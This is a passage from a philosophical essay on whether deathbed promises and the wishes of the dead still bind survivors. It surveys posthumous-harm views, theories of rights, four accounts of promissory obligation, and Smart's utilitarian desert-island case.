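4. Living people, however, can imagine the world after their own deaths, and they care about the people and causes that will still be in it.
5. They can provide for those people and causes only if they can rely on survivors to keep promises and carry out wills.
6. Survivors who ignore the wishes of the dead weaken that reliance, including for themselves, so the living have reason to respect those wishes.

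Partridge imagines that Alfred Nobel's family had overturned the will that established the Nobel Prize and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages. Nobel's life would have been no different. But if people in his day had routinely set wills aside because the dead could no longer care, he might never have written his.

The second step also commits Partridge to the view that a slander does not harm a living person if it circulates in some remote place and never affects them. He accepted this reluctantly, because he thought Joel Feinberg had shown that this case and the case of the dead must be treated alike. He insisted that the slander was still wrong.

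Philosophers disagree about whether this gives the living a duty *to* the dead or only a duty *about* them. Heathwood lists Partridge as someone who accepts posthumous wrongs but denies posthumous harms. *The interests of the dead* (2006) takes him to deny that the living have any responsibilities to the dead, and quotes his remark that it would be absurd to say "We owe X to P, and there is no P". The argument fits a duty *about* the dead better, since everyone with a stake in the practice is alive. Partridge thought that a conscientious son might tell himself he owes it to his father to keep his promise, and that it may be good for him to think so. But Partridge thought the justification lay in the kind of society that people who care about the future would want to live in.

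This account fits the research trust better than Zaina's coffee. People would stop founding trusts if they saw families raid them once the founder died, but nobody would lose confidence in deathbed promises because Zaina drank a cup of coffee alone in her kitchen. Partridge could answer that the practice needs people who keep their word even when nobody is watching. That is a reason to want Zaina to be such a person, but less clearly a reason for her not to drink this particular cup.

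### Rights as control and rights as protection

Saying that Yvonne has a right that Zaina stay unmarried means that Zaina owes it to Yvonne to stay unmarried. Philosophers call such a right a claim-right, and the main theories of rights are attempts to explain what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another.

According to the will theory, the right-holder is the person who controls the duty and so can demand its performance or waive it. This is close to Hart's idea that a promisee has authority over part of the promisor's conduct, and it fits promises well. But Yvonne can no longer demand or waive anything, so on this theory she no longer has a right. The theory also has trouble explaining how young children, animals and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease can have rights, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject it.

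A will theorist could try to use Scarre's reply. While Yvonne was alive, she had control over what Zaina would do years later, and she chose not to give it up. The wedding would go against a choice she made when it was hers to make. This explains why her wishes once had authority, but on the day of the wedding nobody holds the control the theory requires. If the law passes that control to someone else, such as an executor, the right belongs to that person.

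According to the interest theory, a right protects some interest of the person who holds it. Babies have interests even though they can't waive anything, so they can have rights. Whether the dead can have rights depends on whether they have interests, and on which version of the theory is correct. Bowen illustrates two versions with an example in which Ann has a right that Beth not hit her. On the weaker version, Ann has this right if Beth's duty serves Ann's interests, whatever the reason for the duty. On the stronger version, which Joseph Raz made famous, Ann's interests must themselves be important enough to put Beth under the duty.

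The interest theory may also explain what the promise to Yvonne adds to her wish, which the desire-frustration account did not. Bowen thinks it plausible that people have an interest in others keeping promises made to them, even if being stood up one evening turns out well. Zed had no such interest in his cremation, since nobody promised him one. But Bowen notes that this interest may depend on the duty to keep the promise. If people have the interest only because a promise has already created a duty, it can't also explain why the duty exists.

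### Kramer's argument and Bowen's

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher who defends the weaker version of the interest theory for legal rights, argues that the dead can hold such rights. He thinks anything whose condition can improve or deteriorate has interests, even a painting or a building. To work out which of these things could have rights, he compares them with mentally competent adults and asks which similarities and differences matter morally.

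Unlike such adults, the dead are neither animate nor sentient. Kramer answers by counting the aftermath of a person's life as part of the person's existence. The dead continue to influence events, people remember them, and their possessions pass to others. A dead person endures, he writes, "as a multi-faceted presence in the lives of his contemporaries and successors". How long the dead can hold rights depends on how long that presence lasts.

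Bowen agrees that the dead can have rights but is unconvinced by the argument that they have them because they are present in people's lives, since many other things are too. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, for example, is a spiritual entity to the Maori and may matter to them as much as their dead do, but Bowen doesn't think that this alone could give a river rights.

Kramer's view also makes the rights of the dead depend on fame. If Bowen and Shakespeare had been contemporaries, they would have had equal moral status while alive, but Shakespeare would keep his rights for centuries after Bowen had lost his. A notorious tyrant would keep his rights longer than an ordinary decent person. Someone who died with no friends or family would apparently have none at all, although such a person depends more than anyone on strangers to behave well.

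Bowen's other objection concerns moral rights. Suppose kidnappers force their victims to do hard labour and threaten to kill them all if anyone able to work refuses. Each victim plausibly owes it to the others to work. The work also benefits the kidnappers, so on the weaker interest theory they too have a right to it, which is absurd. Bowen concludes that a moral duty is owed to someone only if that person's interests help to justify it. Kramer's argument does not meet this condition, because if the dead matter through their presence in other people's lives, the interests that justify the duty belong to the living.

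The two approaches also differ on whether a dead person's claims weaken over time. Scarre, in *Speaking of the dead*, holds that the victim of posthumous slander is the person who was once alive, and infers that moral status does not decline as the years pass. If that also applies to promises, Yvonne's claim on whoever runs the trust in two hundred years will be as strong as her claim on Zaina. On Kramer's view, her claim will have faded by then, unless the trust itself keeps her memory alive. Kramer's answer is more convenient for later trustees, but it makes her claim depend on how well people remember her.

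Bowen's own argument starts from the interests of the dead. He and the philosopher Larry Temkin once argued that nothing after death can benefit or harm people, but he now thinks they were wrong. He relies on the argument from unfelt harm and adds a point from Jeff McMahan, who found it hard to believe that it matters whether a man's life's work collapses shortly before or shortly after he is killed. Bowen concludes that, unless someone can explain why the timing matters, the dead have interests for much the same reason that the living do, and so they can have rights.

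He asks anyone who disagrees to explain why death is bad for the person who dies, and how something can be bad for people without affecting their experience. Cécile Fabre, who denies that the dead have rights, tries to do both. She holds that an event harms people only if it adversely affects their experience at the time, but she counts preventing experiences, or making them false, as ways of affecting them. If Jill secretly betrays Jack while he is alive, she makes his experience of his life false, but after his death he has no experiences for her to falsify.

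Bowen replies that this misidentifies what is bad about the betrayal. If Jack found out, he might mind having believed something false, but he would also mind that the friendship wasn't real. Likewise, the collapse of someone's work is bad because the person has achieved nothing, whatever they believed about it. This seems right about the living, and it makes Fabre's distinction between the two betrayals harder to defend. But Bowen's argument still depends on the premise that something can be bad for people who never experience it. It shows how posthumous rights could follow from posthumous harm, but gives a hedonist no reason to believe in either.

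### Moral standing and shared membership

Someone has moral standing if they count morally for their own sake, which is less specific than having a right. In *The moral standing of the dead*, Luper (2018) argues that the dead have moral standing because events after death can be good or bad for them. He is responding to the argument that if nothing can be good or bad for the dead, it is hard to see how anyone could owe them anything.

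One of his cases, which Scarre discusses, is a researcher who spends years trying to find a cure for lung cancer within ten years. Luper thinks it is good for the researcher if somebody finds a cure in that time, even after the researcher has died. Belshaw accepts that the researcher has an interest in a cure but denies that a cure after death could be in the researcher's interests, which brings the dispute back to the Experience Requirement.

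Even if Luper is right, Yvonne's moral standing wouldn't be enough to explain why Zaina in particular owes her this. The researcher's interest in a cure doesn't oblige any particular person to find one. If Yvonne has moral standing, Zaina should take her interests into account, but so should everyone else who could affect them.

Bob Brecher, in *Our obligation to the dead*, starts from a promise. He argues that the dead can have interests partly because the idea of a person is "in part, a moral construction". If he is right, biology alone does not determine whether there is still somebody Zaina can owe something to. He thinks of the dead as particular people who belong, with the living, to something like the community across generations that Avner de-Shalit proposed. He also thinks we have obligations to them beyond any promises, because they helped make us who we are.

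This describes Zaina's relationship with Yvonne better than Partridge's argument about social practices does. But critics can say that a community may decide to treat the dead as members even if the dead no longer exist. The wider obligation to the dead is also a poor guide to the promise. If remembering the dead is enough to meet that obligation, as Brecher suggests, Zaina could meet it while married to someone else.

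### Who could complain if Zaina remarried

If Scarre, Bowen or Brecher is right, the wedding could wrong Yvonne herself. David Boonin also takes this view of posthumous wrongs, and *Privacy law and the dead* uses it to argue for a right to privacy after death. Yvonne could not resent what Zaina had done, but Bowen points out that other people could resent it on her behalf. A sister of Yvonne's, for example, could be angry for Yvonne's sake even if the wedding did not harm the sister herself.

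The sister might also have a complaint of her own. *Privacy law and the dead* argues that survivors should have their own claim to privacy alongside the dead person's, and a relative who had relied on a deathbed promise might likewise have a separate grievance. Partridge's argument suggests that the possible complainants also include everyone who hopes that others will keep promises to them after they die. Immanuel Kant's remarks about slandering the dead might widen the group further, since Scarre reads him as holding that such slander affronts humanity as a whole, although Kant also thought that it wronged the dead man. In the case of the promise about marriage, though, it is hard to name a particular living person whom the wedding would wrong, and the living person it would affect most, apart from Zaina, is the partner who has just proposed.

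The wedding might also be wrong without wronging anyone, as Taylor's account allows. Bowen thinks the dead can have rights, but says that duties concerning them could exist even if the dead had no rights. People might have a duty not to hurt animals even if animals had no rights, and that duty might exist for the animals' own sake. In the same way, Zaina might have a duty to stay unmarried for Yvonne's sake without owing it to Yvonne. Nobody could then release her from it, because she would not owe it to anyone.

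## Whether a deathbed promise is still owed to the person who died

The simplest explanation of why Zaina should stay unmarried is that she promised. Zed's survivors also knew what he wanted, but none of them had made him a promise. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman 2015) describes a son who promises his mother to scatter her ashes at her childhood home, and a soldier who promises a dying comrade to deliver a last letter to his family. If they break these promises, the son and the soldier seem to wrong the dead person directly, and this seems different in kind from merely failing to do what a dead friend would have wanted.

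In *Promises to the Dead*, James Stacey Taylor rejects the common belief that a deathbed promise is still owed to the person who died. He notes that many people think such promises are especially binding, and that philosophers arguing about posthumous harm often take it as an axiom that breaking one wrongs the dead. People also plan around the belief. A mother who has devoted her life to the family farm might get her child to promise never to sell it, so that what she worked for will continue. Taylor argues that none of the four main accounts of why we owe it to promisees to keep our promises supports a duty to the mother once she is dead.

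Those accounts are easiest to test on a promise that the promisor can keep only after the death. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood 2011) gives an example. Frank is dying. He has long wanted his wife, Emily, to make peace with their estranged daughter, Gabriela, but Emily has refused for forty years. Now she takes his hand, tells him she is going to sort things out with Gabriela, and asks him to trust her. Frank, visibly relieved, thanks her and dies.

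### Four accounts of why a promise binds

David Hume thought it mysterious that people could create an obligation just by speaking, and compared it to transubstantiation. Modern philosophers have tried to remove the mystery by identifying what the promisor's words do to the promisee. David Owens defends the authority account, T. M. Scanlon the assurance account, Judith Jarvis Thomson the reliance account, and Friedrich and Southwood the trust account.

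| Account | What the promisor does | What is wrong with breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Gives the promisee the right to decide whether she performs the act | She ignores a decision that belongs to the promisee |
| Assurance | Deliberately leads the promisee to expect the act, knowing that he wants to be sure of it | She lets down the expectation she created |
| Reliance | Invites the promisee to make plans that depend on the act | She fails to do what she invited him to plan on |
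| Trust | Invites the promisee to have faith in her character where the act is concerned | She betrays the trust she asked for |

All four are attempts to explain a directed obligation. If one of them is right, Emily should owe it to Frank in particular to contact Gabriela.

### Authority with nobody to hold it

Owens argues that people often value having a say over what others do for its own sake, not only because it helps them predict what others will do or coordinate with them. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. Once Frank is dead, he can't require Emily to keep her promise. Friedrich and Southwood go further and deny that she ever gave him authority over what she does. They argue that we give people authority over us so that they can decide how we act, and Emily and Frank both know that he won't be around to decide anything.

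This seems too quick, because it depends on Frank's dying within moments. If he had lived another week, he could have changed his mind and told Emily to leave Gabriela in peace, which would have released Emily from her promise. So a dying promisee can have authority, at least while he is still alive.

A defender of Owens might add that people can keep their authority even when they are unable to use it. The nineteenth-century anthropologist Nicholay Miklukho-Maklay promised not to photograph a servant who feared that a photograph would endanger his soul. Liberman reports that many people feel Maklay had to keep his word even while the servant slept and would never have found out. The decision about the photograph remained the servant's, even though he couldn't decide anything in his sleep. But the servant still existed and would wake up. If Frank's authority continued after his death, it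 would have to do so without belonging to anyone.

Seana Shiffrin's theory has the same difficulty. She holds that someone who makes a promise transfers to the promisee the right to act otherwise. The son who promised to scatter his mother's ashes has given her the right to decide what he does with them, and Liberman asks where that right can be once she has ceased to exist. Liberman adds that the problem remains even if the dead can be harmed. This seems correct, because the son's failure might be bad for his mother without putting her in a position to decide anything.

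### What Frank expected

Scanlon's account rests on a rule he calls Principle F. Under this rule, Emily must reconcile with Gabriela if six conditions hold, unless she has some special justification or Frank consents to her not doing so. The conditions are that (1) she deliberately leads Frank to expect that she will reconcile with Gabriela; (2) she knows that he wants to be assured of this; (3) she speaks in order to assure him, and has good reason to think she has succeeded; (4) Frank knows that she has these beliefs and intentions; (5) she intends him to know this, and knows that he does; and (6) he knows that she has this intention and knowledge.

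These conditions all concern the moment of promising, and Frank meets the ones that apply to him before he dies. Read literally, the principle binds Emily permanently, since Frank can no longer consent to anything. The problem lies in the reasons for accepting the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon derives it from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and defends it by weighing the promisee's reasons for not wanting to be deceived against the promisor's reasons for deceiving. A living promisee who expected the reconciliation would wait for it and be let down, but Frank will not be waiting. Both the encyclopedia and Liberman therefore list deathbed promises among the problem cases for theories based on expectation.

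The problem may be smaller than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, Scanlon thinks a promisee can be wronged even if they lose nothing and merely expected something that didn't happen. If Emily never contacts Gabriela, what Frank believed when he thanked Emily was false. An assurance theorist could say that Emily wrongs him, provided they accept that later events can disappoint an expectation someone held until death. Someone who thinks a person can be let down only while they still exist will disagree, and Principle F does not settle who is right.

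Friedrich and Southwood notice that Scanlon sometimes comes close to treating assurance as more than a belief, so that people have it only if the thing they expect really happens. This would fit what dying people want from a promise. Frank presumably wanted his wife and daughter to be reconciled, and would not have settled for dying in the false belief that they would be. But it would also make broken promises impossible. If Emily did nothing, she would never have assured Frank of anything, and so would not have made a promise of the ordinary kind that she could break.

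The assurance account also has difficulty with living promisees. It holds that Emily has no obligation until Frank believes her. If he doubts her after forty years of refusal, he therefore can't use the obvious reason for believing her, which is that her promise obliges her to keep it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace press this objection against Scanlon.

Promises seem to bind even when the promisee remains unconvinced. Friedrich and Southwood imagine an unfaithful husband, Albert, who promises his wife Berta to be faithful from now on. She tells him she isn't convinced but will give him one last chance. If he has another affair, he can hardly excuse himself by saying that he never reassured her. Emily's obligation likewise doesn't seem to depend on how persuasive she was.

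Reassuring someone doesn't always amount to promising, either. In another of their examples, Gazza tells Wilko, his local barman, that he has no wish to live in Wagga Wagga and would turn down a job there. Wilko is glad to hear it. If Gazza later changes his mind, he may owe Wilko a warning, but he is free to go. People say many such things to the dying. If Zaina had told Yvonne only that she couldn't imagine marrying anyone else, she would have comforted Yvonne by sincerely saying how she felt, and she could accept the proposal ten years later without breaking her word.

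### Plans made before a death

Friedrich and Southwood use "relying on someone" to mean making plans on the basis that the person will do something. Emily does not invite Frank to rely on her, because both know that he can no longer make plans. If promises bound only through reliance, she would have no promissory obligation to him.

Other dying people do make plans. Suppose the mother in Taylor's example has two children and leaves the farm to the one who promised never to sell it. She has relied on that promise, and her plan fails if the child sells. Yvonne could have set up the research trust in her own will, but she may likewise have left the money for Zaina to deal with because Zaina gave her word.

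In these cases it matters whether events after death can be bad for people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Thomson's view, a promisee is wronged only if relying on the promise leaves her worse off. Leaving the farm to the wrong child left the mother much worse off if its sale is bad for her, but no worse off if nothing that happens after her death can be bad for her. Someone who believes in posthumous harm can therefore use the reliance account to defend a duty to the mother, though not a duty to Frank. The promise about marriage is closer to Frank's case, because it is hard to think of anything Yvonne would have arranged differently if Zaina had refused to make it.

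Even when a dying person did rely on a promise, that reliance may not explain how strictly the promise binds. Friedrich and Southwood describe two prisoners on death row who need each other's help to escape, and who invite each other to count on them. Neither cares about the other's character, since their interests coincide. If one gives fair warning and pulls out before the other has acted on the plan, he has done all he had to. But someone who has made a promise is still bound after giving warning, until the promisee releases her.

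### The trust that Frank gave

Friedrich and Southwood think the trust account succeeds where the others fail. On their view, trusting someone to do something means having some faith or optimism about her character with regard to that action. If Berta believed Albert would stay faithful only because he feared execution for adultery, she would not be trusting him. The action must also matter to the person who trusts. If Berta didn't care where Albert spent his nights, it would be odd to say she trusted him to be faithful.

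Someone who invites another person to trust her to do something acknowledges that it matters to him and offers to do it for that kind of reason. Once he accepts the invitation, or at least doesn't turn it down, she must not betray his trust. Frank could accept Emily's invitation on his deathbed because doing so didn't require a future in which to make plans or decisions. Friedrich and Southwood conclude that if Emily never even tried to make peace with Gabriela, she would wrong Frank and deserve the blame people usually do for breaking a promise.

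Taylor, writing ten years later, includes the trust account among those that fail to support a duty to the dead. Friedrich and Southwood also require that a person who trusts have something at stake and be "in some measure vulnerable" to the other's failure. This condition gives one reason to question their account, because it is not obvious what Frank had at stake in events he would never live to see.

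Those who believe in posthumous harm can answer that Emily's failure would be bad for him. Those who doubt it could answer that people can have something at stake in a thing simply because they care about it. For example, parents can trust a solicitor to look after money for great-grandchildren they will never meet. This second answer fits most of what Friedrich and Southwood say, since they usually require only that the action be important to the person who trusts. If it is good enough, their trust-based account does not need to assume posthumous harm.

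The trust account still needs a victim, however. Frank's trust ended when he died, and critics will ask whether Emily can betray a man who no longer exists. Those who agree with Scarre that the victim of a posthumous wrong is the person as they were when alive can say that she betrays the Frank who thanked her. Taylor, who denies that the dead can be wronged, will say that she betrays nobody. The trust account doesn't help to decide between these views. Friedrich and Southwood take it as obvious, without arguing for it, that Emily would wrong Frank, and count it in favour of their theory that it can explain why. Their case shows that the trust account fits the common belief about deathbed promises better than its rivals do, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

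### Rights, harm and what a promise adds

In *Directed Obligations and the Trouble with Deathbed Promises*, Dressel (2015) argues that neither rights-based nor harm accounts of promising, at least in their current form, can accommodate an obligation to keep a promise that the promisor will not or cannot fulfil until the promisee has died. Rights-based accounts explain the duty to a promisee by the rights that a promise gives him. Harm accounts explain it by the special position to be harmed in which a promise puts him. Dressel grants that both kinds of theory make good sense of many other promises.

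The rights-based accounts need someone to hold the right when the promise is due to be kept, a difficulty Liberman raises for Shiffrin. On the harm accounts, breaking the promise must be able to harm someone. Liberman cites Dressel as doubting that events after death can harm the person who was once alive. If they can't, breaking the promise can't harm Frank.

Even if the dead can be harmed, this gives the harm accounts only limited support. As with Yvonne's wish about marriage, Emily would have frustrated Frank's wish even if she had promised him nothing, so the frustrated wish can't explain his special position. The mother who left her farm to the wrong child has a stronger case, because without the promise she would have left it to someone else.

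Michael Cholbi bases the duty to keep a promise on accountability rather than harm. He argues that a promisor makes herself answerable to the promisee, who may criticise or blame her if she fails, even if the promisee never believed her. Liberman objects that the theory doesn't fit deathbed promises, because the dead no longer expect anything of anyone, even in the sense in which a teacher expects a lazy pupil to work. Gabriela might blame Emily on her father's behalf, but Cholbi's theory is about what promisor and promisee may demand of each other, and Gabriela was not a party to the promise.

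Dressel's conclusion concerns theories on which the obligation is owed to the promisee, so it doesn't show that Emily is free to ignore her promise. Someone can accept the conclusion and look for another source of obligation, or treat the deathbed promise as a reason to revise those theories.

### Promising as a shared practice

Hume and John Rawls explain promises as part of a social practice, which does not end when one promisee dies. Liberman, who surveys eight kinds of theory, finds that deathbed promises pose no special difficulty for these practice-based theories.

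Hume argues that promising is a human invention that lets people cooperate when they can't count on each other's goodwill. If two farmers each need help with the harvest, for example, neither will help first unless he can hold the other to his turn. A farmer who gives his word accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it. People later come to disapprove of broken promises even when their own interests are not at stake, and this moral disapproval adds a second source of obligation.

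Self-interest gives Emily a reason to keep a promise that her relatives know about, but much less reason to keep one that only Frank heard. Liberman makes the same objection using a travelling con artist who borrows money, promises to repay it, and leaves the country. He will never need his victims' trust again, but he plainly owes them their money. So for private deathbed promises, Hume has to rely on moral disapproval.

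Rawls's theory has no such weakness. He describes promising as something like a game whose central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. If the practice is just and people have willingly taken advantage of it, fairness requires them to follow its rules, because they benefit from a practice that other people keep going. Emily took advantage of the practice, because she could relieve Frank's mind after forty years thanks to people generally doing what they promise. If she then did nothing, she would be exploiting everyone who keeps promises.

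Rawls did not spell out the excusing conditions in much detail, so his central rule leaves open whether the promisee's death is one of them. Presumably that depends on how people actually practice promising. Taylor's remark that many people think deathbed promises especially binding suggests that they don't regard the death as an excuse.

The standard objection, which Scanlon made, is that this theory identifies the wrong victim. If breaking a promise is a kind of free-riding, it wrongs everyone who takes part in the practice, whereas we think it chiefly wrongs the promisee. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* makes the point more generally, arguing that a theory can correctly identify which promises bind and still be inadequate if it does nothing to explain why the promisor has an obligation to the promisee, "and not just period".

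That is a serious defect when the promisee is a friend waiting in a restaurant. A sceptic about posthumous wrongs may see it as an advantage in Emily's case, since the people she would treat unfairly are alive. The practice account then supports a duty to keep her promise even if she no longer owes it to Frank.

Kolodny and Wallace combine the two approaches. On their theory, the practice explains why a promisor has an obligation, and the promisee's expectations explain why a breach wrongs the promisee in particular. The theory also explains why Frank should believe Emily. Her words obligate her under the practice, and that obligation gives him a reason to believe her.

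If Frank's expectations stop counting when he dies, the theory still explains why Emily must do exactly what she had to do before, but not why she would owe it to him. Breaking her promise would have wronged him while he was alive, but an hour after his death it would wrong only the public. Many people will find it hard to believe that the victim changes so abruptly. Scarre's slanderer, who doesn't know whether the man he lies about is still alive, prompts the same doubt. The abrupt change is a reason to reconsider the claim that past expectations stop counting, though it would not persuade someone who is sure that the dead can't be wronged.

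### The commitment in the promise itself

On Liberman's own theory, the obligation comes from the speech act of promising, whatever its effects on the promisee. She argues that anyone who promises expresses a resolution, a firm intention to do something and to stick to it even when one no longer feels like it. People are generally committed to acting on their resolutions unless they have a good excuse, and the same commitment applies to promises.

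The resolution is conditional on the promisee's accepting the promise and not releasing the promisor. Frank accepted Emily's promise and never released her. The theory does not require him to be alive when she telephones Gabriela, so it easily explains why she is still bound after his death.

It is harder to explain why Emily is bound *to Frank*. If she had privately resolved to give up smoking and then lit a cigarette, she would have let down only herself. Liberman acknowledges the difficulty and replies that promising, like thanking, apologising and many other speech acts, publicly commits a speaker to what she expresses, even if she is insincere. This may explain why Emily is publicly committed, but it is less clear that it explains why she owes it to Frank, who is dead, to keep her promise.

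Liberman holds that the expressed resolution gives every promise a minimal obligation, to which expectations and close relationships usually add much more. If a death removes some of what they add, Emily's promise to Frank should bind her less strictly than the same promise to a living husband. Many people believe the reverse about deathbed promises. Elinor Mason, whom Liberman quotes, thinks that people who take promising seriously see a reason to keep a deathbed promise "even when the act required is clearly ridiculous". On Liberman's view, they may be right that Zaina has some reason to keep off coffee, but it is not a weighty one.

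### Promises made at a graveside

Emily spoke while Frank could still hear her. Suppose she had instead kept refusing until the funeral and made her promise at his grave. Friedrich and Southwood's account of invitations suggests that she could not have promised him anything there, because an invitation needs at least some chance of acceptance and Frank could no longer accept. They give the example of a frail great-great-grandmother who can't leave her hospital bed. Her family may send her a wedding invitation to make her feel included, but they are not really inviting her to attend.

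People who make graveside promises consider themselves bound by them, and Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues that they can be right. She starts from transaction accounts of promising, on which a promise normally binds only once the promisee consents. She extends these accounts to promises made by proxy and promises to oneself, and concludes that we can make promises to absent people when we are responsible for their moral and personal development.

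This condition is easiest to understand with young children. A father who promises something to his baby daughter might also be in a position to accept it for her, because he is responsible for how she grows up. The condition fits the dead less well. Their development is over, and a grown woman who makes a promise at her mother's grave was probably never responsible for her mother's development. A parent at a child's grave comes closer to meeting the condition. So even if Albrecht is right, her argument may cover only some promises to the dead. Yvonne and Frank don't need her argument, because both accepted the promise in person.

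### What the relationship contributes

Emily was Frank's wife, so it may seem perverse to base her obligation on a theory that would apply equally to strangers. In *I Owe It To Her*, an undergraduate paper, Franchitti (2026) argues that people who are close commit themselves to each other's interests, and understand that some of those interests will outlast one of them. When one dies, the survivor is still committed to those interests because of the person whose interests they were. Franchitti concedes that this may not be an obligation in the traditional sense, since the other party no longer exists.

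She also suggests why deathbed promises might seem especially strict. The dead cannot protect their own interests, so that responsibility falls entirely on the survivors. Frank could have written to Gabriela himself while he was alive, but now only Emily can act on his wish. This explanation is plausible, and none of the four accounts includes it.

However, the relationship doesn't fully explain the obligation created by the promise. Emily was married to Frank, and presumably committed to his interests, throughout the forty years she refused to see Gabriela, yet she seems to have acquired a new obligation when she made her promise at his bedside. A nurse who had met Frank that morning and promised to post a letter for him would also have acquired an obligation. Brink (2005) distinguishes between obligations based on promises and those based on relationships. He thinks a promise to fulfil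 someone's last wishes seems to create an obligation to that person. Without a promise or a role such as executor, he thinks whether the survivor has an obligation depends on their relationship to the dead person and on what the wish was. Zaina's marriage may add weight to her promise, but it can't explain what she owes without the promise.

### Owing it to the living

Taylor proposes that breaking a deathbed promise could wrong the living. He intends this to give some hope to people who depend on such promises, but he claims only that we might have reason to keep them, which allows for cases in which breaking one wrongs nobody.

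Whether breaking a deathbed promise wrongs someone living depends on the details. If Emily told Gabriela about her promise, and Gabriela began to hope for a visit, Gabriela has a complaint of her own. If the farmer's other child gave up any claim to the land because a sibling had promised to keep it, the sale would wrong that child. But if nobody else heard what Emily said to Frank, and Gabriela has long since stopped thinking about her mother, no particular living person has an obvious grievance. A defender of Taylor's proposal would then have to appeal to something like Rawls's practice, in which everyone has a stake.

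Treating the obligation as owed to the living also changes what Emily should do if she fails to keep her promise. Liberman holds that people who break a promise, even for a good reason, usually owe the promisee an explanation or an apology. Emily can't give Frank either. If she owed the reconciliation to Gabriela, she could apologise to her instead, but most people would think that apology incomplete if Emily never felt she had let Frank down.

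Who can release Emily from the promise depends on whom she owes. If she owes it to Gabriela to seek a reconciliation, Gabriela can free her by saying that she wants no contact. If Emily owes it to Frank, Gabriela's refusal might make the promise pointless or impossible to carry out, but Gabriela could not release her mother from it.

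## When a promise to a dead person may be broken

If Yvonne were alive, Zaina could tell her about the proposal and ask to be released from the promise. People get out of most unwelcome promises this way, and they rarely need to work out how strictly the promise binds. If Zaina did take on obligations at Yvonne's bedside, she now has to decide alone whether anything has ended them or outweighs them.

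Breaking a promise for a good reason is different from no longer having a promise to keep. Liberman imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for drinks but drives an injured cyclist to hospital instead. He does the right thing, but he still owes his friend an explanation. If the friend had called off the drinks, or had coerced him into promising, there would be nothing to make up for.

### Substitutes for release

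Zaina might ask what Yvonne would have agreed to. Doctors reason this way when they give blood to an unconscious patient who would probably have consented, an example from David Enoch cited in Hanson's *Respect, agency, and posthumous wishes* (2023). A guess is not usually enough when the promisee is alive. Someone who is sure his friend would excuse him from dinner should still call and ask. But if he can't reach the friend, most people would let him act on a reasonable guess, and Zaina can never reach Yvonne.

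It makes more sense for Zaina to ask what Yvonne would have said when she made the request, had she known what Zaina knows today, than to ask what Yvonne would want now. The second question requires imagining Yvonne alive, in which case the two of them would presumably still be married. Zaina can answer the first fairly well if the request depended on a factual belief, because she can imagine correcting it, but if Yvonne simply wanted something, there is no belief to correct.

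Zaina also wants a particular answer when she guesses whether her late wife would have blessed her wedding. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, describes someone in much the same position, an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. Smart thinks the man will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he will do better to trust ordinary moral rules than his own calculations.

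If Yvonne's sister approves of the wedding, she gives up any complaint of her own, and her opinion of what Yvonne would have said is better evidence than Zaina's because she has less to gain. But she could release Zaina from the promise only if Yvonne had given her that authority, for example by telling Zaina to consult her sister if circumstances changed. Albrecht allows for promises by proxy, but the sister would not meet her condition about responsibility for the absent person's development, because Yvonne was a grown woman. A beneficiary has even less authority, since a scientist who turns down a grant from the research trust does not stop the next applicant from asking for it.

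The remaining option is to accept that nobody can release Zaina. This sounds harsh, but the man who helped the cyclist had no release either. Zaina also wouldn't have to pretend that Yvonne agreed to something. She would then have to decide how much good breaking the promise must do to be justified. Philosophers have argued about that mostly through a story about a desert island.

### The fortune and the jockey club

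Smart imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, Smart decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise.

Smart defends act utilitarianism, which he calls "extreme utilitarianism". On this theory the right action is the one with the best consequences, and "keep your promises" is only a rule of thumb. Breaking a promise usually disappoints the promisee, upsets plans, and makes people a little less willing to trust one another. None of that happens here, because the friend is dead and nobody will find out. Smart concludes that he ought to give the money to the hospital.

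He does admit that breaking his word would slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises, and that he would have to lie whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted. He is fairly sure that in practice he would keep the promise. He also thinks that if a note in a bottle washed ashore and exposed him, other people would be right to condemn him, because condemning an action can do good even when the action was for the best.

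Critics of Smart's answer object that if the friend has a claim on the promiser, breaking the promise secretly doesn't remove it. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) discusses a similar case from W. D. Ross, in which B promises the dying A to give A's property to C, who knows nothing about it, but D would make better use of it. Ross denied that honest people would think about the case as utilitarians do. In another of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, with every side effect counted. One extra unit seems far too little to justify breaking the promise.

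Some utilitarians accept these results. Peter Singer thinks society needs people to have a habit of keeping promises, but doesn't need a rule without exceptions. He expects convinced act utilitarians to give up their ordinary moral convictions before they give up the theory. Jan Narveson argues that most people would not bother to keep a promise once the promisee clearly no longer cared about it. That may be true when promisees change their minds, but the friend on the island died still wanting the jockey club to have his money.

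Páll Árdal suggests that deathbed promises are too unusual to teach us much about ordinary ones. He adds that utilitarians still have a reason to keep them, since people die happier if they know that others generally keep such promises. But Smart's friend has already had that comfort, and nobody else will learn what Smart does with the money. P. S. Atiyah therefore thought secret deathbed promises remained a problem for theories like Smart's.

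Alastair Norcross tries to explain why we approve of people who keep such promises. In his example, John promises his dying grandfather to return a statue to the long-abandoned temple his grandfather stole it from. On the way, a merchant offers John a moderate sum for the statue, and selling it would do the most good. Norcross thinks John should sell, but that someone properly committed to keeping promises would find it hard to do so. If John were the kind of person who could sell the statue, he might do less good over his life. Liberman replies that on this account it is still wrong for John to return the statue, which is the conclusion critics find unbelievable.

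Another fair objection is that real promisors rarely know that breaking a promise would do more good. They may misjudge the consequences or favour themselves, so they will usually do better to keep their word. This is good advice for Zaina, but it doesn't settle a case where the hospital would clearly do more good.

Smart's calculation leaves out the possibility that breaking the promise may be bad for his friend. If frustrated desires can be bad for people after they die, a utilitarian should count the friend's wish along with the patients' needs. That wish could easily decide Ross's case of the single extra unit, but it is unlikely to outweigh the needs of a hospital full of sick people.

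#### Judging the rule instead of the act

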